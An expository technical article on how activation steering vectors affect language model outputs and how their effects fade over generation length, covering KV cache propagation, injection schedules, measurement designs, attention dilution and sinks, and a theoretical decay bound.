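# Decay of activation steering effects over generation length and token position

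## How steering vectors act on a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed vector to some of the model's internal states, which shifts the output, for example into another language or towards more frequent refusals. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version in which adding the difference between a model's states for the prompts "Love" and "Hate" turned the continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love.

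A response can run to thousands of tokens, and a shift that is obvious in the first sentence may have disappeared by the tenth. Whether the shift lasts depends on how the model's architecture allows steering at one token to affect later tokens.

### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The chosen token becomes part of the text, and the computation runs again.

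Inside the model each token starts as a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, which passes up through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this stack in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Write h(t, l) for the state of token t after layer l. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer then makes two additions:

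m = h(t, l−1) + attention over h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1)

h(t, l) = m + feedforward(m)

After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the state at the newest position into next-token probabilities. The feedforward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

For attention, the model computes three further vectors from each token's state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token up to and including the current one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

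weight on token j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The result is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these attention weights. A token's key therefore governs how much attention the token receives, and its value what it contributes. Each layer runs several such "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices. It matters for steering that layer l computes its keys and values from the states output by layer l−1, before layer l has added anything.

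Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the keys and values of past tokens never need recomputing. The program that runs the model stores them in the KV cache. It fills the cache for the whole prompt in a first pass, usually called the prefill (*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, 2026), and then adds new keys and values at every layer for each token the model generates.

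In an unsteered model, the key-value cache only saves computation. The same text always yields the same keys and values, so recomputing the cache from the text would give the same continuation. But once a steering vector has been added, the cache can hold keys and values that the text alone does not determine.

### Building the vector

A steering vector is usually a difference of averages. The researcher collects two sets of examples that differ in the wanted property and in as little else as possible, runs the model on both, records the state at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts:

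v = (mean state with the property) − (mean state without it)

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and the method records the model's activations at that letter. Averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise that remains with a single pair of prompts, which is what Turner and colleagues had used.

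Output language is a convenient example because readers can see at which word the effect stops. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B towards Italian. They averaged over 30 pairs of contrasting prompts. Each prompt contained four worked examples, with English questions answered in Italian in one prompt of the pair and in English in the other. They computed a separate vector for each generation step and added it to the output of every attention head in every layer, whereas most other work adds one vector to the residual stream at one layer.

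That common form of the intervention is a single line. At the chosen layer and position, the program replaces the state h by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient. A negative coefficient pushes the other way. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a user who wanted to eat only dessert at every meal; with a sycophancy vector at layer 13 and a coefficient of 2 the model called this a great idea, and with −2 it advised against it.

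Coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly because the papers scale their vectors differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at whatever length the subtraction produces, while *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses vectors of length one. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) also uses vectors of length one but multiplies α by the length of the current state, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as that state. Even a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the layers above, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), so the same vector can have different effects at the fifth token and the five-hundredth.

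### The path of one injection

Suppose a 32-layer model receives one of the prompts Scalena and colleagues used, "Name two types of desert biomes." Without steering, the model begins its answer with "Two types". Now suppose a program adds αv for Italian once, to the output of layer 13 at the last token of the prompt.

Layers 1 to 13 have already run at that position, so their cached keys and values are unchanged. Layer 14 is the first to receive the altered state. It computes an altered query, key and value from that state, so it gathers somewhat different information from the earlier tokens. It adds its output to the altered state and passes the sum to layer 15, and so on up to layer 32. The immediate effect is a change in the final state and therefore in the next-token probabilities. For example, "Due", the Italian for "two", may now be more likely than "Two".

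After the pass, the cache holds clean keys and values for this position at layers 1 to 13 and altered ones at layers 14 to 32. (Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of the chosen layer, so the altered entries start one layer lower. When vectors are added at every layer, as in the Italian experiments, only the first layer's entries stay clean.) Every later token that attends to this position at layer 14 or above picks up some of the alteration. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the effect as moving vertically, up through the remaining layers, and horizontally, to future tokens.

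The steering signal moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one token to a later one. A later token first attends to the altered keys and values in layer 14, so its state changes only from the output of layer 14 onwards, and its own cached keys and values change only from layer 15. A third token that receives the signal through the second token, rather than directly from the original position, first receives it in layer 15.

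Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the effect that steering has through the cache. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, while the model processed a prewritten first exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked, in a second turn, whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were identical with and without the vector, so any difference in the answer had to come through stored keys and values. When the prompt also included a document on how such information could travel through the cache, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without injection to 39.9% with it. Without the document, it went from 0.2% to 0.3%. Steering can therefore affect later output through the cache, but the size of the effect can depend heavily on what the later tokens are about.

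The other way steering affects later tokens is through the generated text. If the model samples "Due", that word becomes the input at the next position and passes through all 32 layers, including the 13 that the cached alteration cannot reach. From then on it is ordinary context, and an Italian opening makes further Italian more likely, just as it would if a person had typed it.

This route depends on which words the model generates, so it can fail. In the Italian example, when Scalena and colleagues steered only the first generation step, the model produced "Due" (Italian for "two"). Without the vector, the next steps continued it as the English word, giving "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". With the vector present at every step, the same model wrote "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono il deserto roccioso", in fluent Italian. A less ambiguous first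 word might have kept the model in Italian for longer.

Each token position has its own residual stream, which runs upwards through the layers. The forward pass for the next token starts from that token's embedding, so the sum at the output of layer 13 includes αv only if the program adds it again. The first injection can influence later tokens only through the cache or the words already generated. To apply the vector directly at later tokens, researchers must repeat the injection at each one.

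### Injection schedules

Papers on steering share a formula but choose different token positions for adding the steering vector v. *A Coin Flip Per Token* writes the addition at position t as m_t·αv, where α is the coefficient and m_t is 1 if the position receives the vector and 0 if it does not. An injection schedule is the list of m_t values, together with the coefficient at each position if it varies.

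The most familiar schedule sets the switch to 1 at every generated token. Panickssery and colleagues steer all positions after the user's prompt and none within it. Each new token receives the vector and also attends to earlier response tokens that received it, while the prompt remains visible but unsteered. Other work steers the prompt as well, and "full" steering can mean either, so it helps to check which one a given result used. The vector can also be added at every step with a decreasing coefficient. One schedule that Scalena and colleagues tried lowers the coefficient linearly from a maximum to zero at the last step.

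Prompt-only schedules stop steering before the response begins. Turner and colleagues add their vector at the front of the prompt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors for a handful of prompt tokens, for instance the first two and the last two, and apply them during the prefill but not during generation (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*). An injection at an early prompt token has no useful immediate effect, because the prompt already fixes the next word. It can affect the response only through attention to that position, and Bao and colleagues accordingly describe their method as working mainly by implicitly editing the KV cache.

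The model's state at the last prompt token produces the first token of the response, so a steering vector added there affects that token directly and also changes what is stored in the cache. *Steering Awareness* adds the vector only at this token, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start at the same token and steer for a short span, one or five tokens in most of their tests, then stop. They compare this to prompting, which also acts only at the start but can control a long answer.

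Other schedules fall between these extremes and steer only some tokens. To make a reasoning model spend less time rechecking its own work, Vitenko adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, which number about 36 per answer and make up roughly 3–5% of all tokens. The edited states stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. *A Coin Flip Per Token* steers each position with a fixed probability p.

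The last kind of schedule edits the key-value cache rather than the residual stream. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt normally, then add vectors once to the stored keys and values at a single position, at all layers, and generate from the modified cache. The forward pass at that position is already over, so the change doesn't propagate to higher layers there and affects the response only when later tokens attend to that position. The edit can also alter the low layers, which an injection at layer 13 would leave unchanged.

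A coefficient that suits one steering schedule can be far off for another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used coefficients of up to 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token. For both models, the maximum was 5 when steering every prompt token and 3 when steering every prompt and response token. The number of steered positions cannot fully explain these differences, because the maximums were also 50 and 80 when steering all the output tokens and none of the prompt. Comparing two schedules at the same coefficient may therefore be uninformative, and a fair test has to tune the coefficient for each.

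## What counts as decay of a steering effect

Even with a well-chosen coefficient for each schedule, it is ambiguous to say that a steering effect "decays". Suppose a model steered towards Italian is still writing Italian 200 tokens after the last injection. The output looks the same whether the altered cache is still pushing the model towards Italian or the Italian already written is the only thing keeping it there.

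### Formulas for the three effects

P(w | y, C, a) is the probability that the next token is w after text y. C is the cache for every token before the newest one, and a is the steering coefficient at the newest token, whose state produces the prediction. The cache is clean if the model ran over y without the steering vector, and steered if it ran over the same y with the vector added at the scheduled positions.

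The immediate effect compares two runs that differ only in the injection at the newest token:

immediate(w) = log P(w | y, C, α) − log P(w | y, C, 0)

The cache-carried effect compares two runs that differ only in the cache, with no injection at the newest token in either:

cache(w) = log P(w | y, steered C, 0) − log P(w | y, clean C, 0)

A value of 0.7 means the steered cache roughly doubles the token's probability. The text must be identical in both runs, so the researcher feeds it to the model instead of letting the model sample. This procedure is called teacher forcing.

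An effect carried by the cache can change an answer even when the text so far shows no sign of it. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30. On one prompt, the model answered 17. They then raised the activation of a single neuron at the last position before the answer, which amounts to adding a fixed vector there, and removed the edit before the model processed the first digit. Both answers began with 1, but the edited run gave 15, so the change at the second digit came through the cache.

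Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, tracked this kind of difference over distance, using prompts instead of steering vectors. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The researchers then fed the same poems back after a prompt that asked for a rating, and recorded how far each token's probability moved. The average shift was 0.034, and it was largest near the beginning. Their fitted curve halves about every 84 tokens, but the fit covers only tokens 10 to 100, so the level where it flattens out is an extrapolation. Rewording the original request without changing its meaning also moved probabilities, by 0.010. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for such a curve, because almost any change to the earlier context leaves some difference. Vitenko compared steered and clean caches over fixed reasoning traces and found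 that the cache changed later tokens very little.

The text-carried effect needs a different kind of score. Two texts that diverged 50 tokens ago are in the middle of different sentences, and the probability of one particular token means little across them. A researcher can instead score the behaviour itself. For Italian, this could be the log-odds

B = log [P(next word is Italian) / P(next word is not Italian)]

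and then

text-carried effect = mean B(steered text, clean cache) − mean B(unsteered text, clean cache)

"Steered text" means words that the model wrote under steering. The means are taken over many sampled responses because any single response may be unusual. Replacing log P with B in the other two formulas puts all three effects in the same unit.

### The two-by-two test

Pairing each of the two texts with a steered and a clean cache gives four measurements, all taken with the vector switched off at the newest token. Steered generation produces the steered text and its steered cache, and rerunning the model over that text without the vector produces a clean cache. Generation without steering produces the unsteered text and its clean cache, and rerunning the model over that text with the vector added at the scheduled positions produces a steered cache.

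The numbers below are invented values of B for a model that received one injection for Italian at the last prompt token.

| Text | Cache | B at token 5 (invented) | B at token 200 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Steered | Clean | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Unsteered | Steered | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Unsteered | Clean | −4.0 | −5.0 |

At token 5, the next word in the steered run has a 95% probability of being Italian. Swapping in a clean cache lowers B from 3.0 to 2.0, so the cache-carried effect on this text is 1.0. The text-carried effect is 2.0 − (−4.0) = 6.0. By token 200, the probability of Italian has risen to 98%, but swapping the cache no longer changes B on either text, so the cache-carried effect is zero. The output stays Italian because the text-carried effect has grown to 9.0. Someone who only counted Italian words would wrongly conclude that the injection was still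 working at full strength.

Something similar happens with ordinary prompts. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, let small models write freely after prompts in different languages and trained a classifier to identify the prompt from a short window of output. After 512 tokens, the classifier was still right 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, against 50% for guessing. Differences in detail, phrasing and genre were no longer detectable. But when Xiang fixed the continuation, the effect of the prompt's language on the hidden states faded about as fast as the effect of a one-word change. In free writing, the language persisted because each new word followed others in the same language. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen responses switched language partway through. The free-writing test used only three scenes, so the percentages are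 rough.

Results on brief steering are ambiguous in the same way. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the first one to five tokens could still influence how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. They say their experiments do not distinguish between a lasting internal state and an effect carried forward through the generated words. Regenerating the final answer from a clean cache would be one way to tell these apart.

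Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to the full two-by-two test. Their vector separates pleasant from unpleasant states of mind. Over 12 turns, a model described two arbitrarily named "zones", with steering on for one and off for the other. It then chose between them with steering off. The score was the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other. In OLMo-2-32B, more positive steering raised this score even when the researchers recomputed the cache from the transcript without the vector, so this effect was text-carried. Keeping the original cache raised the score further. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and the researchers added the vector only while building the cache. Five of the seven models they tested showed robust cache-carried effects.

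### Why the effects need not add up

In the invented numbers for token 5, the steered cache raises B by 1.0 on the steered text but by 1.5 on the unsteered text. Starting from unsteered text and a clean cache, changing the cache alone adds 1.5 and changing the text alone adds 6.0, yet changing both adds 7.0 rather than 7.5. The gap is the interaction between text and cache:

interaction = B(steered, steered) − B(steered, clean) − B(unsteered, steered) + B(unsteered, clean) = −0.5

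where each bracket gives the text and then the cache. Splitting the total of 7.0 into shares for text and cache is possible, but the shares depend on which of the two the researcher changes first.

The effects interact because the layers above an injection are nonlinear. Attention exponentiates its scores and normalizes them to sum to one, and a feedforward layer's response to a given change depends on the rest of the state. An injection at the newest token also acts on a state that earlier text and altered cache entries have already changed, so its immediate effect doesn't simply add to the others.

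At the shared digit 1, Huang and Liu replaced either the output of one attention head or the outputs of the other heads together. Both replacements restored the answer 17 and made similar direct contributions to the prediction, but their final effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the later feedforward layers fixed, the difference shrank to 0.0025, so those layers accounted for nearly all of it.

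The interaction between text and cache may often be modest. Berg and Kaiser measured the cache-carried effect once on steered text and once on unsteered text, and the two estimates differed detectably in only three models, by 11–16%. This is reassuring for one kind of behaviour, a choice at the end of a conversation, but it is weaker evidence about output language, where the text can push the score so far that the cache can add little.

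### Distance from the last injection and from the start

"The effect at token 300" can mean the effect 300 tokens after the start of the response or 300 tokens after the last injection. These distances are about the same if the program steers only the last prompt token. If it steers every generated token, the distance from the start grows while the distance from the last injection stays at zero. Of the four common schedules in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, two steer only the prompt, so both distances grow together. The other two include all output tokens, so only the distance from the start grows. Vitenko's injections at paragraph breaks reset the distance from the last injection dozens of times in one answer.

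A falling score therefore has different explanations under different steering schedules. After a single injection, the stored signal may be fading. When the vector is added at every step, a decline means that the same vector has less effect on later states or that something in the growing context counteracts it. Measuring how long the signal lasts after a long steered passage requires switching the vector off partway through generation and counting tokens from there. Even then, a score ten tokens after one injection is not comparable to a score ten tokens after 500 injections, because the context then includes 500 steered positions and the text the model generated at them.

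### Measurements that resemble decay, or hide it

Scores with a floor or a ceiling can hide a weakening effect. In one of Vitenko's tests, steering against self-doubt kept the share of paragraphs starting with a phrase such as "Wait" between 0% and 0.5% at every position up to the 50th paragraph. The behaviour clearly stayed suppressed, but the score would have been the same if the vector's push had halved by the 50th paragraph and was still more than enough. Log-odds are more informative here because they can keep changing when a percentage is stuck near 0 or 100. A lower coefficient would also leave room for a change to show.

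The unsteered baseline can also drift. In the same test, 16.0% of the first five paragraphs opened with doubt without steering, compared with 46.8% of the 31st to 50th. Steering removed 99–100% of this doubt in both ranges, so its effect nearly tripled in percentage points but barely changed as a share of the baseline. Both scales are valid, but a curve of steered scores alone would not show the drift, so the steered score at each position should be compared with the unsteered score there.

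Some behaviours have few opportunities to appear late in a response. A tense vector has little to act on until the model is about to write a verb, and *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that steering works best just before the generated verb. The same vector on the same sentence could succeed, do nothing or ruin the text depending on where the researchers added it. Averaging over all tokens would mix these cases, and steering would seem to have weakened in a passage that simply had few verbs. Counting successes per opportunity avoids this. Length causes a related problem, because only long answers have a 50th paragraph. In another experiment, the vector from Vitenko's doubt test cut the average answer from about 2,160 tokens to 1,240, so the steered answers that reach a 50th paragraph may come from a different mix of questions than the unsteered ones.

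Collapse, the breakdown of steered text into repetition or incoherence, can distort a score in either direction. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models that were writing summaries. Strong steering for toxicity often produced loops of toxic keywords, which a classifier could count as a success. Steering towards a topic raised topic scores up to a strength of 2, but at 5 the text degraded and the scores fell. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) has a judge label the target behaviour and the readability of the text separately. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reruns any response that reaches a limit of 2,056 tokens with a limit of 4,096, and applies a stability check before blinded judging. Discarding collapsed responses can bias a study of decay, though, because if more responses collapse at later positions, the late part of the curve describes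 only those that stayed coherent.

A response may also contain the steered content and then take it back, which lowers its overall score even though the steering signal has not faded.

### Single answer tokens

Much of the evidence on steering comes from multiple-choice questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, for example, used 36 datasets with two options per question. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, show how such an evaluation works. They add the vector at the last token of the question and read off the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) of the two possible answers, such as A and B. Their measure is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other. The change that steering makes to this measure equals

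immediate(target answer) − immediate(other answer)

because the term that turns logits into probabilities cancels. The evaluation thus measures an immediate effect at distance zero. A thousand questions give a thousand measurements at distance zero, and none of them shows what would happen at the second token. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar objection, that methods like that of Tan and colleagues fall short of capturing steering in open-ended generation.

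The immediate effect can be partly an artefact of the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues found that, in some datasets, a vector worked much better when the target answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse, even though they had balanced the letters when building it. For many behaviours, the vector pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half the questions.

A short answer can still be used to measure persistence if the injections end before the answer begins. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, the injections ended before the one-line choice.

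### Random vectors as a control

Adding any large vector disturbs a model's states, which can change word choice or response length whatever the vector's direction. The standard control is a random vector of equal norm, added at the same positions. In Vitenko's test, random vectors left doubt at 43.1% in the 31st to 50th paragraphs, close to the unsteered 46.8%, while the steering vector reduced it to zero. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. A persistence curve needs this control at every distance, because the disturbance from a random vector may fade at a different rate.

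When a comparison uses vectors of equal length, that length has to be measured on the vector the program actually adds. Huang and Liu compared their chosen neuron with a hundred random neurons whose output weights had the same length, but they point out that this does not equalise the change to the residual stream, because the change also depends on how active each neuron is.

Random directions may also be too weak a control, since they are unlikely to correspond to anything the model represents. Berg and Kaiser therefore also tested vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor. Some of these moved the choice the same way whether added or subtracted, which suggests a general effect of steering. A real effect of the intended direction should reverse when the coefficient changes sign, and the valence vector showed this reversal most clearly.

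## Attention to unsteered context

The unsteered context consists of the visible tokens at whose positions the program did not add the steering vector. A cache-carried effect reaches later tokens through attention, and because attention weights sum to one, unsteered tokens take weight away from steered ones. One simple explanation for a fading effect is that the unsteered context keeps growing.

### Dilution

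In a head with uniform attention, all the scores q·k are equal, and each of the n visible tokens gets a weight of 1/n. If the program steered m of them, their combined share of the attention is

steered share = m / n

If a program steers all 30 tokens of a prompt and none of the response, the steered positions make up 9% of the visible context after 300 response tokens (30 of 330) and 1% after 3,000. Xiang calls this decline "dilution". It is slower than exponential decay because the share halves only when the context doubles. Going from 9% to 4.5% takes another 330 tokens, and the next halving takes 660.

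Now suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, all unsteered, and the program adds the vector at every response token. After 100 response tokens, the steered share is 100/1,100, again 9%, but this time it is rising. It reaches 50% after 1,000 response tokens, because the number of unsteered positions stays fixed while the number of steered positions grows.

The table below adds two more schedules. Steering one response token in 25 resembles Vitenko's injections at paragraph breaks.

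| Steered positions | 100 response tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a 30-token prompt, no response tokens | 23% | 9% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Every response token, after a 1,000-token prompt | 9% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| One response token in 25, after a 1,000-token prompt | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% | 3.2% |
| The first 100 response tokens, after a 1,000-token prompt | 9% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

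The steered share of the context grows while the program steers a larger fraction of new tokens than of earlier ones, and falls once steering stops. If the program steers one token in 25, the share levels off at 4%.

These percentages cover only what the newest token receives through attention. When the program steers every token, the newest token also has the vector in its own residual stream, regardless of the steered share. A low steered share is therefore a much bigger problem for prompt-only steering than for steering at every step.

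### Uneven attention and attention sinks

Real heads prefer some tokens to others. If the attention score of every steered token exceeds that of every unsteered token by g, each steered token gets r = exp(g) times the weight, and

steered share = m·r / (m·r + n − m)

With r = 10, the steered 30-token prompt gets half of the attention after 300 response tokens and 9% after 3,000. With uniform attention, it fell to 9% after 300. A tenfold preference therefore allows ten times as much unsteered text before the share drops to the same level, but it doesn't prevent the drop. A preference for recent tokens makes the share drop faster. Once the response is longer than 50 tokens, a head that attends only to the last 50 gives no attention to a steered prompt. If every response token is steered, the same head attends only to steered positions from then on.

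In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the heads of several LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models by which position was most often the largest contributor to the output. They multiplied each token's attention weight by its value vector, since a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. The current token dominated in only 5.8–17.2% of heads, depending on the model. In the other heads, either the first token of the text dominated or no single position did.

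The first token matters because many heads use it as an attention sink, putting most of their weight on it even though it is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker on a typical prompt. If a sink takes 80% and the head spreads the rest evenly, a steered share of 9% shrinks to just under 2%. The unsteered share shrinks in the same proportion, from 91% to 18%, so their ratio doesn't change.

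Attention to the sink does change the total amount that the head adds to the residual stream. Mudarisov and colleagues found that value vectors at the sink were 3–10 times shorter than typical ones in all five models they measured. A head that attends mainly to the sink therefore adds little and leaves the current token's state nearly unchanged. With prompt-only steering, less of the signal reaches the current token. With steering at every step, the sink may even help, because the vector is already in the newest token's state and the head mixes in less unsteered material.

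Sinks also slow the spread of a change from token to token. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the model's representations changed with and without the beginning marker. They changed much more without it. A sink should also slow the spread of a steering signal, although Barbero and colleagues did not test steering vectors.

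Researchers disagree about whether a sink is only a place to put unneeded attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes it as storing extra attention without contributing to the values. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sinks actively suppress other tokens' contributions. In its experiments on a Llama 8B model, scaling the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2–30 steadily raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The sink's value vector tends to point away from those of content tokens, and it seems to cancel small contributions that would otherwise add noise. If so, a steered prompt that gets 1% of the attention could have less influence than that percentage suggests.

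*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* cites earlier work reporting that periods and newlines can also become sinks. Vitenko adds the vector at paragraph breaks, which consist of newlines, so their actual share of attention may be far from the value in the table's one-in-25 row.

### Instruction drift

The idea that early text loses influence because attention moves away from it comes from research on chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts (instructions at the start of the conversation, such as "Always reply in French") and let them talk for eight rounds. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a probe question, and a short program scored the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations,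 LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's.

They then measured how much attention the system prompt received in LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they show, the prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Under uniform attention, the share would instead fall smoothly, in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the context. To explain this, they prove in a simplified model that generated tokens stay within roughly the same narrow range of directions as the prompt, while text from someone else widens that range.

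The plateau matters for steering because each response is a single turn. In a head like this one, a steered prompt would keep most of its share of attention throughout the response, and dilution would begin only when the user wrote again. But the published plot covers one head and 12 conversations, so it shows that such heads exist, not that they are typical.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore the lost attention with a method called split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, the method raises it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%. For a given drop in score on a general knowledge test, this kept instructions at least as stable as two alternatives did, one of which was repeating the system prompt. This shows that extra attention helps, but it would probably help even if something else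 had caused the drift. Li and colleagues present attention decay as a hypothesis.

Marklová and colleagues, whose experiment on poems is described earlier, instead measured a prompt's influence within one response. Repeating their experiment with more prompts showed that a single decay curve is unreliable. The first run gave a halving distance of about 84 tokens. A second run with the same pair of prompts gave about 33, and across all 12 pairings of a writing prompt with a rating prompt, the distance ranged from 12 to 77 tokens.

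They also tested four other models with 7–9 billion parameters. In every model, the influence of the rating prompt was largest at the beginning of the poem and then fell, but in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it stayed above the level that rewording alone produces. Some of the prompt's influence can therefore last through 100 tokens of fixed text, the longest span measured.

### Xiang's theorem

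Xiang studied hidden states instead of output probabilities and proved a limit on how long the difference between two prompts can last. Two prompts of at most P tokens come before exactly the same continuation. Write δ(l, i) for the length of the difference between the two runs' residual streams after layer l, at the i-th token of the continuation. The token is the same in both runs, so δ(0, i) = 0, and any difference in higher layers must have come through attention. In a model with L layers, after t tokens,

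δ(L, t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

or O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t) for short. C depends on the model's weights but not on t or P. For large t, the division by t outweighs any fixed power of the logarithm, so the difference goes to zero. The "no-hair theorem" of the paper's title is a result in physics, which states that a black hole retains almost no trace of the matter it formed from.

The proof requires attention scores to lie between fixed limits −B and B, which they do because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing queries and keys. It also requires that the states not be too close to zero before this rescaling, since dividing by a tiny length would magnify small differences. Xiang checked this second condition on sequences of about a thousand tokens but did not prove it. The theorem doesn't cover sliding-window attention, where a token can attend only to a fixed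 number of recent tokens and dilution eventually stops.

The first step of the proof is dilution. If all scores lie between −B and B, the largest weight that any single token can receive is

exp(B) / (n · exp(−B)) = exp(2B) / n

so the whole prompt receives at most P·exp(2B)/n. Uneven attention can multiply the prompt's share by a large constant, but the share must still fall as the context grows.

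The second step follows the difference through one layer:

δ(l, i) ≤ K₁·δ(l−1, i) + K₂·[average of δ(l−1, j) over j = 1, …, i] + K₃·P/i

The first term is the difference the token already had. The second, relay, comes from attending to continuation tokens that have themselves absorbed something from the prompt. The third comes from attending directly to the prompt, and it shrinks as 1/i because of dilution.

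The last step applies the bound layer by layer. The continuation tokens are still identical when they enter the first layer, so only the third term remains and the difference is at most proportional to 1/i. In the second layer, relay averages such differences over all earlier tokens. The average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/i is roughly (ln i)/i, so this layer can add a factor of ln i. Each further layer can add another, which gives the power L−1 in the theorem.

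Xiang also solved exactly a simplified model in which every head attends uniformly and each layer multiplies the difference by a fixed gain. With a 30-token prompt and a gain of 1, chosen here for illustration, the difference falls about ninefold between tokens 300 and 3,000 after the first layer, which has no relay, and about sixfold after the second. When every layer has the same gain, the difference decays with exactly the logarithmic factors in the theorem, so no better general bound is possible.

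A similar bound applies to the next-token probabilities, so if the text is held fixed, a prompt's influence on each next token also shrinks toward zero. Small influences can still add up over a long response. An effect that falls as 1/t has the same total between tokens 1,000 and 10,000 as between tokens 100 and 1,000.

The theorem establishes that the difference must eventually fade, but only measurements can show how fast it fades in a response of realistic length. The theorem meaningfully limits the difference only when t is much larger than P·exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at a given token. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17–18, so for a 30-token prompt, t would have to be far above 700 million tokens.

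### Measured rates

Xiang measured the difference in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The main test used 100 prompt pairs of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Eight passages of human-written text followed each pair. Averaging over the passages isolated the part of the difference that did not depend on the passage, and its size fell roughly in proportion to t^(−α).

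An exponent of α = 1 means pure dilution. In the first layer of trained models, where relay is impossible, α was mostly between 0.87 and 1, but it was 0.74 in the smaller Qwen model. Beyond the first few layers, it was about 0.55–0.7. At these rates, a difference at token 1,000 is still 20–28% of its size at token 100, compared with 10% under pure dilution.

Extrapolations depend heavily on whether the decay is fitted with a power law or an exponential. The exponential fitted to Marklová and colleagues' first run would leave less than 0.1% of the effect over the same stretch, apart from its poorly determined floor. The two results do not contradict each other, because Marklová and colleagues measured output probabilities over 100 tokens, while Xiang measured hidden states over 1,000 or more. However, a halving distance estimated from the first 100 tokens does not reliably predict the decay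 over the first 1,000.

How much the prompts differed at first hardly affected how fast the difference faded. In the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed by a single word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences, which made a larger difference to begin with. Differences between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

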